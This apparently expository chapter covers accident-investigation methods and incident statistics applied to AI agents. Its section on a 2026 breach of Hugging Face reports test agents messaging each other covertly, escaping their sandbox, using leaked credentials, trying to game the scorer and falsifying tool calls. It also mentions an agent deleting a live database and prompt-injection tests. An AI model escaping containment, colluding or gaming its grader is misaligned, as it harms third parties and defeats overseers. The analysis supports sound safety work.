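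Other researchers, led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited habits like constant attention to small failures for this record. Leveson and colleagues think this reply has the same flaw as Perrow's theory, because air traffic control isn't tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and spaced aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Engineers therefore largely choose how tightly coupled a system is, and they often accept tighter coupling because loosely coupled systems tend to be less efficient.

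### Reason's layers of defence

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or machine. Others come from latent conditions, which are hidden weaknesses that designers and managers create. A tired nurse picking up the wrong drug is an active failure, while the understaffed ward and the near-identical packets are latent conditions. Nearly all accidents involve both kinds.

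According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), Reason's Swiss cheese model took ten years to develop and owes much to John Wreathall, an engineer who worked with him. It became popular partly because the picture is so simple, but people interpret it differently. In a survey about what the holes stood for, specialists in healthcare quality and safety answered an average of only 2.7 of 5 questions correctly.

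The picture also leaves out why the holes line up. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, complain that most methods of accident analysis look at events and don't capture how an organisation changes over time. A company that cuts its maintenance budget every year, for example, may weaken several defences together, in which case their joint failure is not a coincidence.

### Leveson's account of lost control

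Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when the people and devices in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks. A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Each one gives instructions based on feedback and its model of the process. The operators at Three Mile Island acted sensibly on a false model, because the indicator light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

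She developed two methods from this model. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards before an accident. The handbook that she wrote with John Thomas in 2018 gives four steps, applied here to the shop:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the limits that would rule the hazards out. The shop could lose money by paying a customer who already has her refund, so it needs a rule that nobody gets the same money twice.
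2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The manager sets the policy, the agent proposes refunds, the checker approves them and the payment tool pays. The bank sends its notices of reversed payments to the accounts department.
3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe, using the four cases in the table below.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The agent pays a second time because the bank's notices never reach it.

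| When a control action is unsafe | Example: paying a refund |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The agent never pays a customer whom the shop owes |
| The controller takes it and creates a hazard | The agent pays after the bank has returned the money |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the customer has sent the goods back |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps paying a monthly credit after the customer has all her money back |

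The repair is to send the bank's notices to the payment tool as well, so that it can refuse the second refund.

After an accident, investigators can use Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which has five parts:

1. Collect the facts, and identify the hazards and the limits that should have contained them.
2. Draw the control structure that existed to prevent this kind of loss.
3. For each controller, work out what it should have done, what it did and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
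4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to save money.
5. Recommend changes, and assign somebody to check that they work.

Both methods take time and training. They don't rank hazards, so a team that identifies forty unsafe control actions still has to decide where to start. Two analysts may also draw different control structures and reach different conclusions. More fundamentally, almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

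Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson compared the approaches in 2014 by analysing a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in England with three methods, including one based on Reason's model and one based on Leveson's. The method based on Leveson's model expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly, but the one based on Reason's presented the findings more concisely. Underwood and Waterson concluded that Reason's model was still usable. An investigator short of time could reasonably start with a method based on Reason's model and save CAST for accidents in which nothing obviously broke.

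### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The board can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule.

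The US National Transportation Safety Board relies on the companies involved for much of its technical knowledge. Under the party system, the board invites organisations such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to help gather facts, and the FAA takes part by right. A party cannot send lawyers or insurers. It can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis.

The board's report gives a probable cause and recommendations but does not decide who is liable. Federal law bars people from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Department of Transportation must respond to recommendations within 90 days, though it may reject them.

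When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024, the board looked beyond the factory workers who had not put back four bolts. It gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide those workers with adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing. After a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters during the investigation, the board cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information.

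In 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation warned that the party system creates conflicts of interest, because the companies that help gather facts often expect to be sued over the accident. The board accepts this risk because the companies provide expertise it could not afford to employ. The board must also name a probable cause, which can make an accident with many causes look simpler than it was, although it usually lists contributing factors too.

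### Root-cause analysis in hospitals

When a patient dies or suffers serious harm unexpectedly, an American hospital usually carries out a root-cause analysis. A team from the hospital reconstructs the event, keeps asking why each step happened, and proposes changes. The method came from industry and spread after the main accrediting body for hospitals began to require it in the 1990s.

*The problem with root cause analysis*, a 2017 article by Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues, describes the method's weaknesses. The name encourages teams to look for one cause, when most events have several. Teams also have to judge their own colleagues and managers, often with little training in investigation and a deadline of a few weeks. Because each hospital studies only its own events, nobody may notice that the same pump has caused trouble in ten hospitals.

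Also in 2017, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 of these analyses from an American academic hospital. Training made up a fifth of the proposed solutions, and reminders of existing policy about 15%. Such fixes are cheap, but they don't change the pump, the packaging or the staffing. The same kinds of event kept recurring over the eight years covered. This gives little reason to rely on training as a remedy, though the analyses may still have helped, since nobody knows how many events would have happened without them.

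### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, issued an order explaining the causes.

A Knight technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the switch started the new feature on seven servers and the old function on the eighth.

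The old function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest the function. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and traded 397 million shares.

Someone who wanted a single root cause could stop at the missed server and recommend that technicians take more care. The SEC's order shows how many controls were also missing:

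- Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.
- Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- No automatic limit stopped new orders when the firm's own holdings grew far beyond what it could afford.
- Staff had no adequate instructions for such an emergency. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then began to run the old function too.

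The last mistake fits Leveson's account well. The staff reasonably suspected the code they had just installed, and they had no feedback to show that the fault lay on the server that lacked it. A correct installation would have prevented this loss, but a firm limit on Knight's holdings would also have contained errors nobody had foreseen.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software. They also exploited weaknesses in that service to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details, along with weaknesses in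 Hugging Face's systems, to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents copied four private code repositories and obtained some of Hugging Face's own credentials.

The agents ran mostly on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that powered the rest.

#### Who investigated, and with what access

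OpenAI investigated the breach with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's account is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment. They agreed on seven questions with the company, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

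They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main research model. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mention in the text, including some details of how it trained and used the main model.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They checked samples of its work, found errors and warned that they couldn't rule out deception by the model, which had taken part in the attack. They had originally planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly, which suggests that a shorter investigation would have produced a much poorer account.

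#### The agents and the test

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board took part. Many wrote in their reasoning text that the activity was out of bounds and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the other agents. At least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to an excerpt quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

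The design of the test contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board, so agents with apparently impossible tasks were far more likely to end up there. Agents were also more likely to join when OpenAI allowed them to do more reasoning.

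The investigations differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If that is right, removing the impossible tasks might have removed the main reason for the behaviour, but hiding the answers more carefully would not have.

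Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, since an agent could also have reported that it was stuck. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, or for going outside a task's limits to finish it. Both habits became more common as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developer intends) as of security.

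#### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using both the notes and the internet without permission.

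On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and discovered the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained full control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

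OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted the company the following day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

A CAST analysis would list these events alongside the controls that should have prevented them. The table is one possible version, based on the two reports.

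| Control | What it should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Discourage agents from breaking the limits of a task | It sometimes rewarded them for doing so |
| Design of the test | Give agents tasks they could solve by permitted means | Many tasks were probably impossible |
| The shared service | Supply software and keep agents apart | Agents used it to communicate and reach the internet |
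| On-call staff | Stop a dangerous test | They advised on 27 June that it could continue |
| Leaders of the response | Understand the first break-in before restarting the tests | They did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning text | Warn staff of dangerous plans | It had focused on internal coding work more than on research tests |

Investigators using CAST also ask why each decision seemed reasonable. A hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, which may explain the advice of 27 June, but OpenAI doesn't give the reason. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep records of how staff approve decisions and pass warnings upwards. An outside investigator of this incident would need those records and would need to interview the people on call.

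Perrow's account partly fits the incident. Nobody had planned for a software store to become a message board, and a discovery by one agent could reach hundreds of others within hours. But OpenAI had chosen to run tens of thousands of agents at once on a shared service, so this was not an unavoidable part of testing AI. Reason's model, in which holes in the defences line up by chance, needs a change because the agents searched for holes and told each other where they were. A second barrier adds little protection against such agents if it depends on the same service as the first.

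OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, though OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. An alert is also not enough, since staff had one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which more directly addresses how staff respond to alerts.

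#### What the limited scope left out

Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded how effective the safeguards were, how much damage was done and whether OpenAI's planned changes would work. OpenAI's own report covers most of these subjects, but no independent investigator has published a check of it. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it came out.

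Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge the developer's remedies. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

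The two reports also seem to disagree about the evidence. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls, all of them small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different logs, which an investigator with direct access to OpenAI's systems could have checked.

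### Using these methods on machine learning

In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues examined whether people who build machine learning systems could use STPA and FMEA. They interviewed 30 practitioners about how they handled social and ethical risks, then showed them the two methods. Existing practice was disjointed and inconsistent, and the interviews suggested that either method could give it structure. The main obstacle was the industry's speed, because a team may release a new version before it has finished analysing the old one. The interviews recorded first reactions, so they can't show whether the methods would have prevented any harm.

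In a later study, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to systems that generate images from text. Many of the hazards they found came from the way models, users and development teams interacted, so testing the image model alone would not reveal them.

Simon Mylius, whose earlier work used language models to suggest causes of incidents, applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025. He took an existing safety argument for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak secret information. He listed the unsafe control actions and worked out how some of them could arise. With STPA, he found causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and he suggests using it to check companies' existing safety plans. He tested it on paper and on only one scenario. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have identified the shared service in time by doing the same exercise, although a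 diagram of everything the agents could reach would have included it.

Like FMEA, STPA can't cover everything an agent might do. Analysts can instead focus on the permissions people give the agent and on staff decisions about starting, monitoring and stopping it.

### Should the law require independent investigations?

EU rules do not require an outside investigation of an AI incident, even one that a developer has reported. GovAI argues for one, at least for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In its policy brief, Zaheed Kara says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. GovAI would also require developers to plan repairs and have someone check that they make them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

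The terms at OpenAI are good evidence for GovAI's case. When the NTSB investigates a crash, it decides the scope and controls what the manufacturer may disclose. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to the scope of its own investigation in advance and could edit the result. It seems to have used this power sparingly, but another company might not. An investigator who needs a company's invitation also has a reason to avoid offending it.

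A legal requirement could make staff less candid. Wijk and colleagues found many of the OpenAI researchers they spoke to forthcoming, but staff who expect a lawsuit may say less to an official who can demand answers. The NTSB reduces this problem by leaving liability to the courts and keeping its reports out of damages claims, and an AI investigator would need similar protection. GovAI also proposes testing safe harbour arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.

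Few people outside the largest developers know how to investigate a swarm of agents, so a new agency might have to hire from the companies it would examine. A party system would let it borrow engineers from those companies while its own staff wrote the conclusions. RAND's warning about conflicts of interest would apply even more strongly because there are so few of these companies.

Another concern is that the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model, the tools and the test. But the board publishes preliminary facts within weeks, and an AI agency could do the same. It could also order the developer to keep the model and its records, so that the full investigation remained possible.

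Developers can fairly object that a full public account would teach attackers how to repeat a breach and give competitors details of a model's training. Some parts of a report will have to be carefully redacted for a time, but that doesn't mean the company under investigation should decide which parts.

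## Counting incidents without misreading the counts

The AI Incident Database has roughly tripled in three years, but that doesn't mean AI systems fail three times as often. To find the failure rate, an analyst has to divide the number of failures by the number of opportunities for failure (the denominator). Suppose the online shop's refund agent pays 10 wrong refunds out of 10,000 requests in one month, and 20 out of 30,000 a few months later. The count has doubled while use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 in every 10,000 to fewer than 7.

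*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four reasons why reported AI harms might double in a year: the systems may fail more often, people may report more of the failures, detection may improve, or use may double. Each would call for a different response, and nobody can tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

### Departures and flight hours

Airlines record every departure, which gives them a good denominator for accident rates. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. For 2024, it counted 54 among 37.9 million, or 1.42 per million.

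ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports 85 accidents for 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. ICAO and IATA, the airlines' trade association, both count about 38 million flights, so their accident rates differ mainly because they define an accident differently. IATA requires a death or major damage, while ICAO's definition, in Annex 13, also includes serious injuries. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, and IATA's include some others. These differences probably also explain why fatal accidents fell from ten to four between 2024 and 2025 by ICAO's count but rose from seven to eight by IATA's. Anyone who compared IATA's rate for 2024 with ICAO's for 2025 would think flying had become much more dangerous.

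A definition can also come to cover different events while its wording stays the same. IATA classes damage as major if repairs cost more than a million dollars or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It hasn't adjusted this rule for inflation since 2005, so the rule now also includes less severe accidents, and the published rates understate how much safety has improved.

The choice of denominator can even reverse a trend. According to ICAO, fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures in 2025, but deaths rose from 65 to 78 per billion passengers because one accident killed 260 people. Fatal accidents per departure are more useful to an airline checking whether its precautions prevent crashes, while deaths are more useful to a government assessing the human cost.

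Rates also vary widely from year to year when the numbers are small. IATA's accident rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, went from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025. The 2025 rate reflects four accidents in about 62,000 flights. Worldwide rates vary too, with ICAO (2025) reporting a rise from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. An average can also hide large differences between operators. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 3.09.

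Airline accident rates are best measured per departure because most accidents happen on or near the ground, and a twelve-hour flight has only one take-off and one landing. American statistics for general aviation, which includes private flying, use flight hours instead. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 209 fatal accidents in the 2017 financial year and 211 in 2020. The counts are almost the same, but the rate rose from 0.83 to 0.91 per 100,000 hours because pilots flew less in 2020.

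Nobody logs all these flying hours centrally. The NTSB's *Aviation* takes them from a separate FAA survey, so the denominator of the accident rate is an estimate. *Overall Accident Data*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives 1,097 accidents in 28.4 million hours for 2023, or 3.86 per 100,000 hours. If that total overstated the hours flown by a tenth, the rate would be about a tenth too low.

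### Why NASA's reports cannot measure frequency

NASA's confidential reporting system receives roughly a thousand times as many reports as there are airline accidents worldwide, but NASA warns against using it as a source of statistics. *Runway Incursions* (2008), a NASA set of 50 reports about aircraft, vehicles and people in the wrong place on a runway, explains that none of the system's data are a random sample, because people choose whether to report. NASA received several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their altitude, and could not tell whether that was more than half of all such events or a small fraction. If near-collisions seem more common in one area than another, pilots there may just be more willing to report them.

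NASA accepts the counts as a minimum. If it receives 881 reports of aircraft leaving their assigned track, at least 881 such events have probably happened. This assumes that the reports are true, which NASA doesn't investigate, and that each one describes a different event. NASA's analysts therefore combine reports of the same event into one record.

Trends in the yearly totals can be misleading. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 107,879 reports for 2019, 65,656 for 2020 and 106,087 for 2023. The 39% fall in 2020 is poor evidence that flying became safer, because airlines grounded much of their fleets in that first year of the pandemic. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, gives a similar warning about its national database of voluntary reports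 from hospitals and other providers.

Measuring how often incidents happen requires a random sample. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) compares this to measuring crime. Police statistics leave out crimes that nobody reports, so since 1972 the American government has also surveyed households about crimes they have suffered. The two sources give similar totals for serious crimes that victims usually report, but their totals for other crimes can differ widely.

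NASA tried a similar survey of pilots, but its reliance on their memory was a weakness. The National Academies had serious concerns about the accuracy of the data, and found that pilots often rounded their answers to numbers ending in 0 or 5. AI developers can avoid relying on memory by drawing a random sample of traces and reading what the agents did.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry depends on what people choose to publish, so it has the same limits as NASA's database. To build it, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needs a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. The curators left out another 52 leads because they couldn't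 retrieve a source.

A record can be a single event, an attack campaign, a joint security advisory or a newly discovered weakness. Ten articles about one event make one record, and so does a campaign with thousands of victims. If somebody discloses a weakness and an attacker exploits it later, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question about harm. These rules stop publicity from inflating the total, but they also count incidents of very different sizes equally. For example, one record covers software that people downloaded more than 30,000 times, while another covers code that ran on 16 people's machines.

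Kumar and colleagues also separate realised harm, where somebody suffered a real consequence, from demonstrated capability, where a researcher showed that harm was possible. The database that Replit's agent deleted is realised harm. The email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data is demonstrated capability, because nobody documented an affected customer. How an event became public largely determines which kind it is:

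| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| An agent or other AI system failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Somebody found a weakness and disclosed it responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

#### Why 24% is not the risk of using an agent

To study what agents do, Kumar and colleagues narrowed the 487 records to the 336 in which a generative AI system acted. They excluded cases where the AI was only a target, where a person acted on its output, or where the machine did not use generative AI. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

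A company can't read the 24% as the chance that its agent will hurt somebody, because the registry has no records of the runs in which nothing happened. The percentage also depends heavily on what researchers publish. Of the 336 records, 242 are disclosed weaknesses or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved harm. The other 94 are real attacks and failures, and 78 of those involved harm. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with the same proportion involving harm, the percentage would have been about 15% without any change in how agents behaved.

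A few prolific publishers also have a large effect on the share of records that involve realised harm, which is 24% overall (81 of 336). One independent research website supplied 75 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that website, the share rises to 31% (81 of 261), and without the ten largest sources it is 40% (67 of 166). The usual 95% confidence interval for the overall share is 20% to 29%, but it widened to 15% to 38% when Kumar and colleagues allowed for similarities between records from the same website. Neither range accounts for incidents that nobody disclosed.

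The figures for autonomy are even easier to misread. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants are weaknesses or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue as if each group had the same mixture of disclosures. The shares were then 42% for assistants, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These records therefore don't establish that greater autonomy is more dangerous, though it may well be.

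#### What the InjecAgent tests leave out

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent is a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents, made by pairing each of 17 tools a user might need with each of 62 attacks. In every case, a tool returns text that hides an attacker's instruction, so the whole set tests prompt injection.

Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the 12 kinds of system in their registry and matched them to three: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, while 92 cases in the registry do not. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a live database without anyone tricking it, as Replit's did.

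Subtracting from the registry's own totals shows that 44 of the 92 records concern physical machines without generative AI. Only 38 concern generative agents that acted, and 34 of those involved realised harm. That is still enough to justify tests with no attacker, such as giving an agent a vague instruction or more access than it needs. The counts can't determine how many such tests to write, because they don't measure how common each failure is. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

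### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the shop tries its refund agent on 300 requests before launch and finds no wrong refunds. The failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a 1% rate, each request would have a 0.99 chance of success, so the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff for ruling out a failure rate.

The same reasoning works for any number of runs, n. The highest plausible failure rate, p, is the one that gives a clean record a 5% chance:

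(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained in 1983 to doctors who might think a treatment was safe because none of their few patients had come to harm. At the 1% upper limit, the shop would make 100 wrong refunds in 10,000 monthly requests, so 300 clean runs are less reassuring than they may seem. One failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean runs.

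The rule works only if the test runs resemble real use and are independent of one another. If the shop repeated ten requests 30 times each, it may have learned little more than it would from ten clean runs, after which a failure rate of up to 26% is still possible. Somebody must also have checked the results well enough to notice a failure. The shop would need new runs after changing the model.

The limit doesn't cover deliberate attacks. It can also be too low if agents recognise a test and behave differently, as some did at Trajectory Labs when they noticed the copied website.

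### Estimating the incidents nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They then make a second catch and count how many have marks. Analysts can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the total number of incidents if they have two separate lists.

Suppose customers' complaints reveal 60 wrong refunds in a month. An auditor who has not seen the complaints reads a selection of the agent's traces and finds 40 wrong refunds, of which 20 are also among the complaints. Half of the auditor's cases led to complaints, so complaints probably reveal about half of all wrong refunds. If 60 is half, the total is about 120:

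estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (60 × 40) ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different refunds, so about 40 of the estimated 120 remain undiscovered. The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. If only 10 cases had matched, the estimated total would have been 240.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of a wrong refund.
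- The shop can tell when two entries describe the same refund.
- Being on one list makes a refund neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every wrong refund had the same chance of appearing.

Public AI catalogues badly violate the third assumption. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both rely heavily on the news, so both are likely to include a famous case and miss an obscure one. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If one catalogue copied all its cases from the other, the formula would give an estimate of zero undiscovered incidents.

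Kumar and colleagues don't use their 115 duplicates to estimate how many incidents they missed, because their sources overlap and were not sampled at random. The shop can do better by having the auditor read randomly chosen traces, so that the selection doesn't depend on whether a customer complained. This method would still miss any refund that left no evidence in the trace and gave the customer no reason to complain.

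### What went wrong with the banks' models

Banks also tried to estimate how much they could lose in disasters they had never experienced. The models that Basel II let them use for operational risk had to estimate the annual loss that a bank would exceed only once in a thousand years. Banks had to use at least five years of their own loss records, which they supplemented with outside data, such as ORX's, and their experts' judgment.

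The rule of three shows how little such records can establish. Ten years without a ruinous loss are consistent with an annual chance of up to 26%, but the banks had to estimate an event with an annual chance of 0.1%. They could do so only by fitting a curve to their ordinary losses and extending it far beyond the data.

An invented example shows how much the estimate of a rare loss depends on the curve. A bank records ten losses a year for ten years. Of these 100 losses, ten exceed €1 million and one exceeds €10 million. Over a thousand years, the bank would have about 10,000 losses at this rate. If losses ten times as large are always ten times as rare, the worst would be about €1 billion. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits the same two facts but falls away faster, so the worst loss would be about €215 million. The bank can't tell from its records which curve is right, and it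 needs less capital if it chooses the lower figure.

The models' results varied widely between banks. The Basel Committee concluded that the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare, and in December 2017 it replaced them with a formula based mainly on the size of the bank's business. The formula also adjusts for the bank's average annual losses over ten years, though national supervisors may leave this adjustment out. It probably predicts rare disasters no better than the models did, but it gives the same result for two banks with the same accounts.

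An AI developer with thousands of minor incidents and no catastrophe could easily repeat the banks' mistake. Its records could support a good estimate of how often its agents make small unauthorised changes, but not a precise figure for the chance that an agent disables a power grid. The developer would also have a commercial reason to prefer the curve that gave a low probability.

### Choosing a denominator for agents

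Santoro points out that self-driving vehicles largely escape the problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Medicine is harder. A hospital could divide the harm by every output of an AI system, by every decision in which a doctor responded to one, or by every patient visit in which such a system was running. Each choice would give a different rate for the same harm. Agents offer at least four options:

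| Denominator | Where it works best | Main weakness | Who usually has the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Agents that do similar tasks | A run can last seconds or days | The company using the agent, and often the developer |
| Actions, such as tool calls | Long tasks with many steps | Reading a page counts as much as deleting a database | Whoever runs the software that carries out the calls |
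| Hours of operation | Agents that work continuously | A faster agent does more in an hour | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| Runs with a particular permission | A specific harm, such as a wrong payment | An agent may gain access that nobody gave it | The company that connected the tools |

The choice of denominator can reverse the result, as it did with ICAO's figures. Suppose an old agent makes five tool calls per run and causes two incidents in 1,000 runs. Its replacement makes 50 tool calls per run and causes four incidents in the same number of runs. The new agent causes twice as many incidents per run but only a fifth as many per tool call. If both agents do the same job, the shop should care about the rate per run, because customers want a refund however many tool calls it takes.

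Permissions are often the best starting point for choosing a denominator, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't use it to break into another company. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found four breaches, which is one in every 120 million transcripts, or one in 2.3 million among those with signs of internet access. Even the second figure probably understates the risk, since the breaches happened in hacking tests and most of those transcripts may have had nothing to do with hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, found unpermitted actions in 10 of 122 runs of a single test. That 8% is a real rate, but it applies only to that test and the models in it.

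No organisation has all the figures. A developer can count the requests to its own models but may not know which tools a customer has connected or whether an action succeeded. The customer knows this only about its own agents. Victims can count the attacks in their own logs, but they can't see how many agents behaved properly. Nobody can count all the runs of a model that people have downloaded to their own machines.

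A catalogue could ask whoever reports an incident how many comparable runs took place in the same period and what the agent had permission to do. Developers may regard exact numbers as commercially sensitive, so a catalogue could accept a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 runs. It would also need a fixed rule for what makes runs comparable, or a company could lower its incident rate by including thousands of trivial runs. Public sources are no substitute for asking, since the tool access field in Kumar and colleagues' data is "unknown" in all 487 records.

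## Turning a catalogue into changes and checking that they work

A catalogue prevents incidents only if somebody uses it to change a system. Safety engineers rank fixes by how little they depend on anyone's attention. The best fixes remove the hazard or make the error impossible, and the weakest warn people or retrain them. After an accident, managers often choose a reminder or a training course because it is the quickest option.

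### Strong and weak fixes

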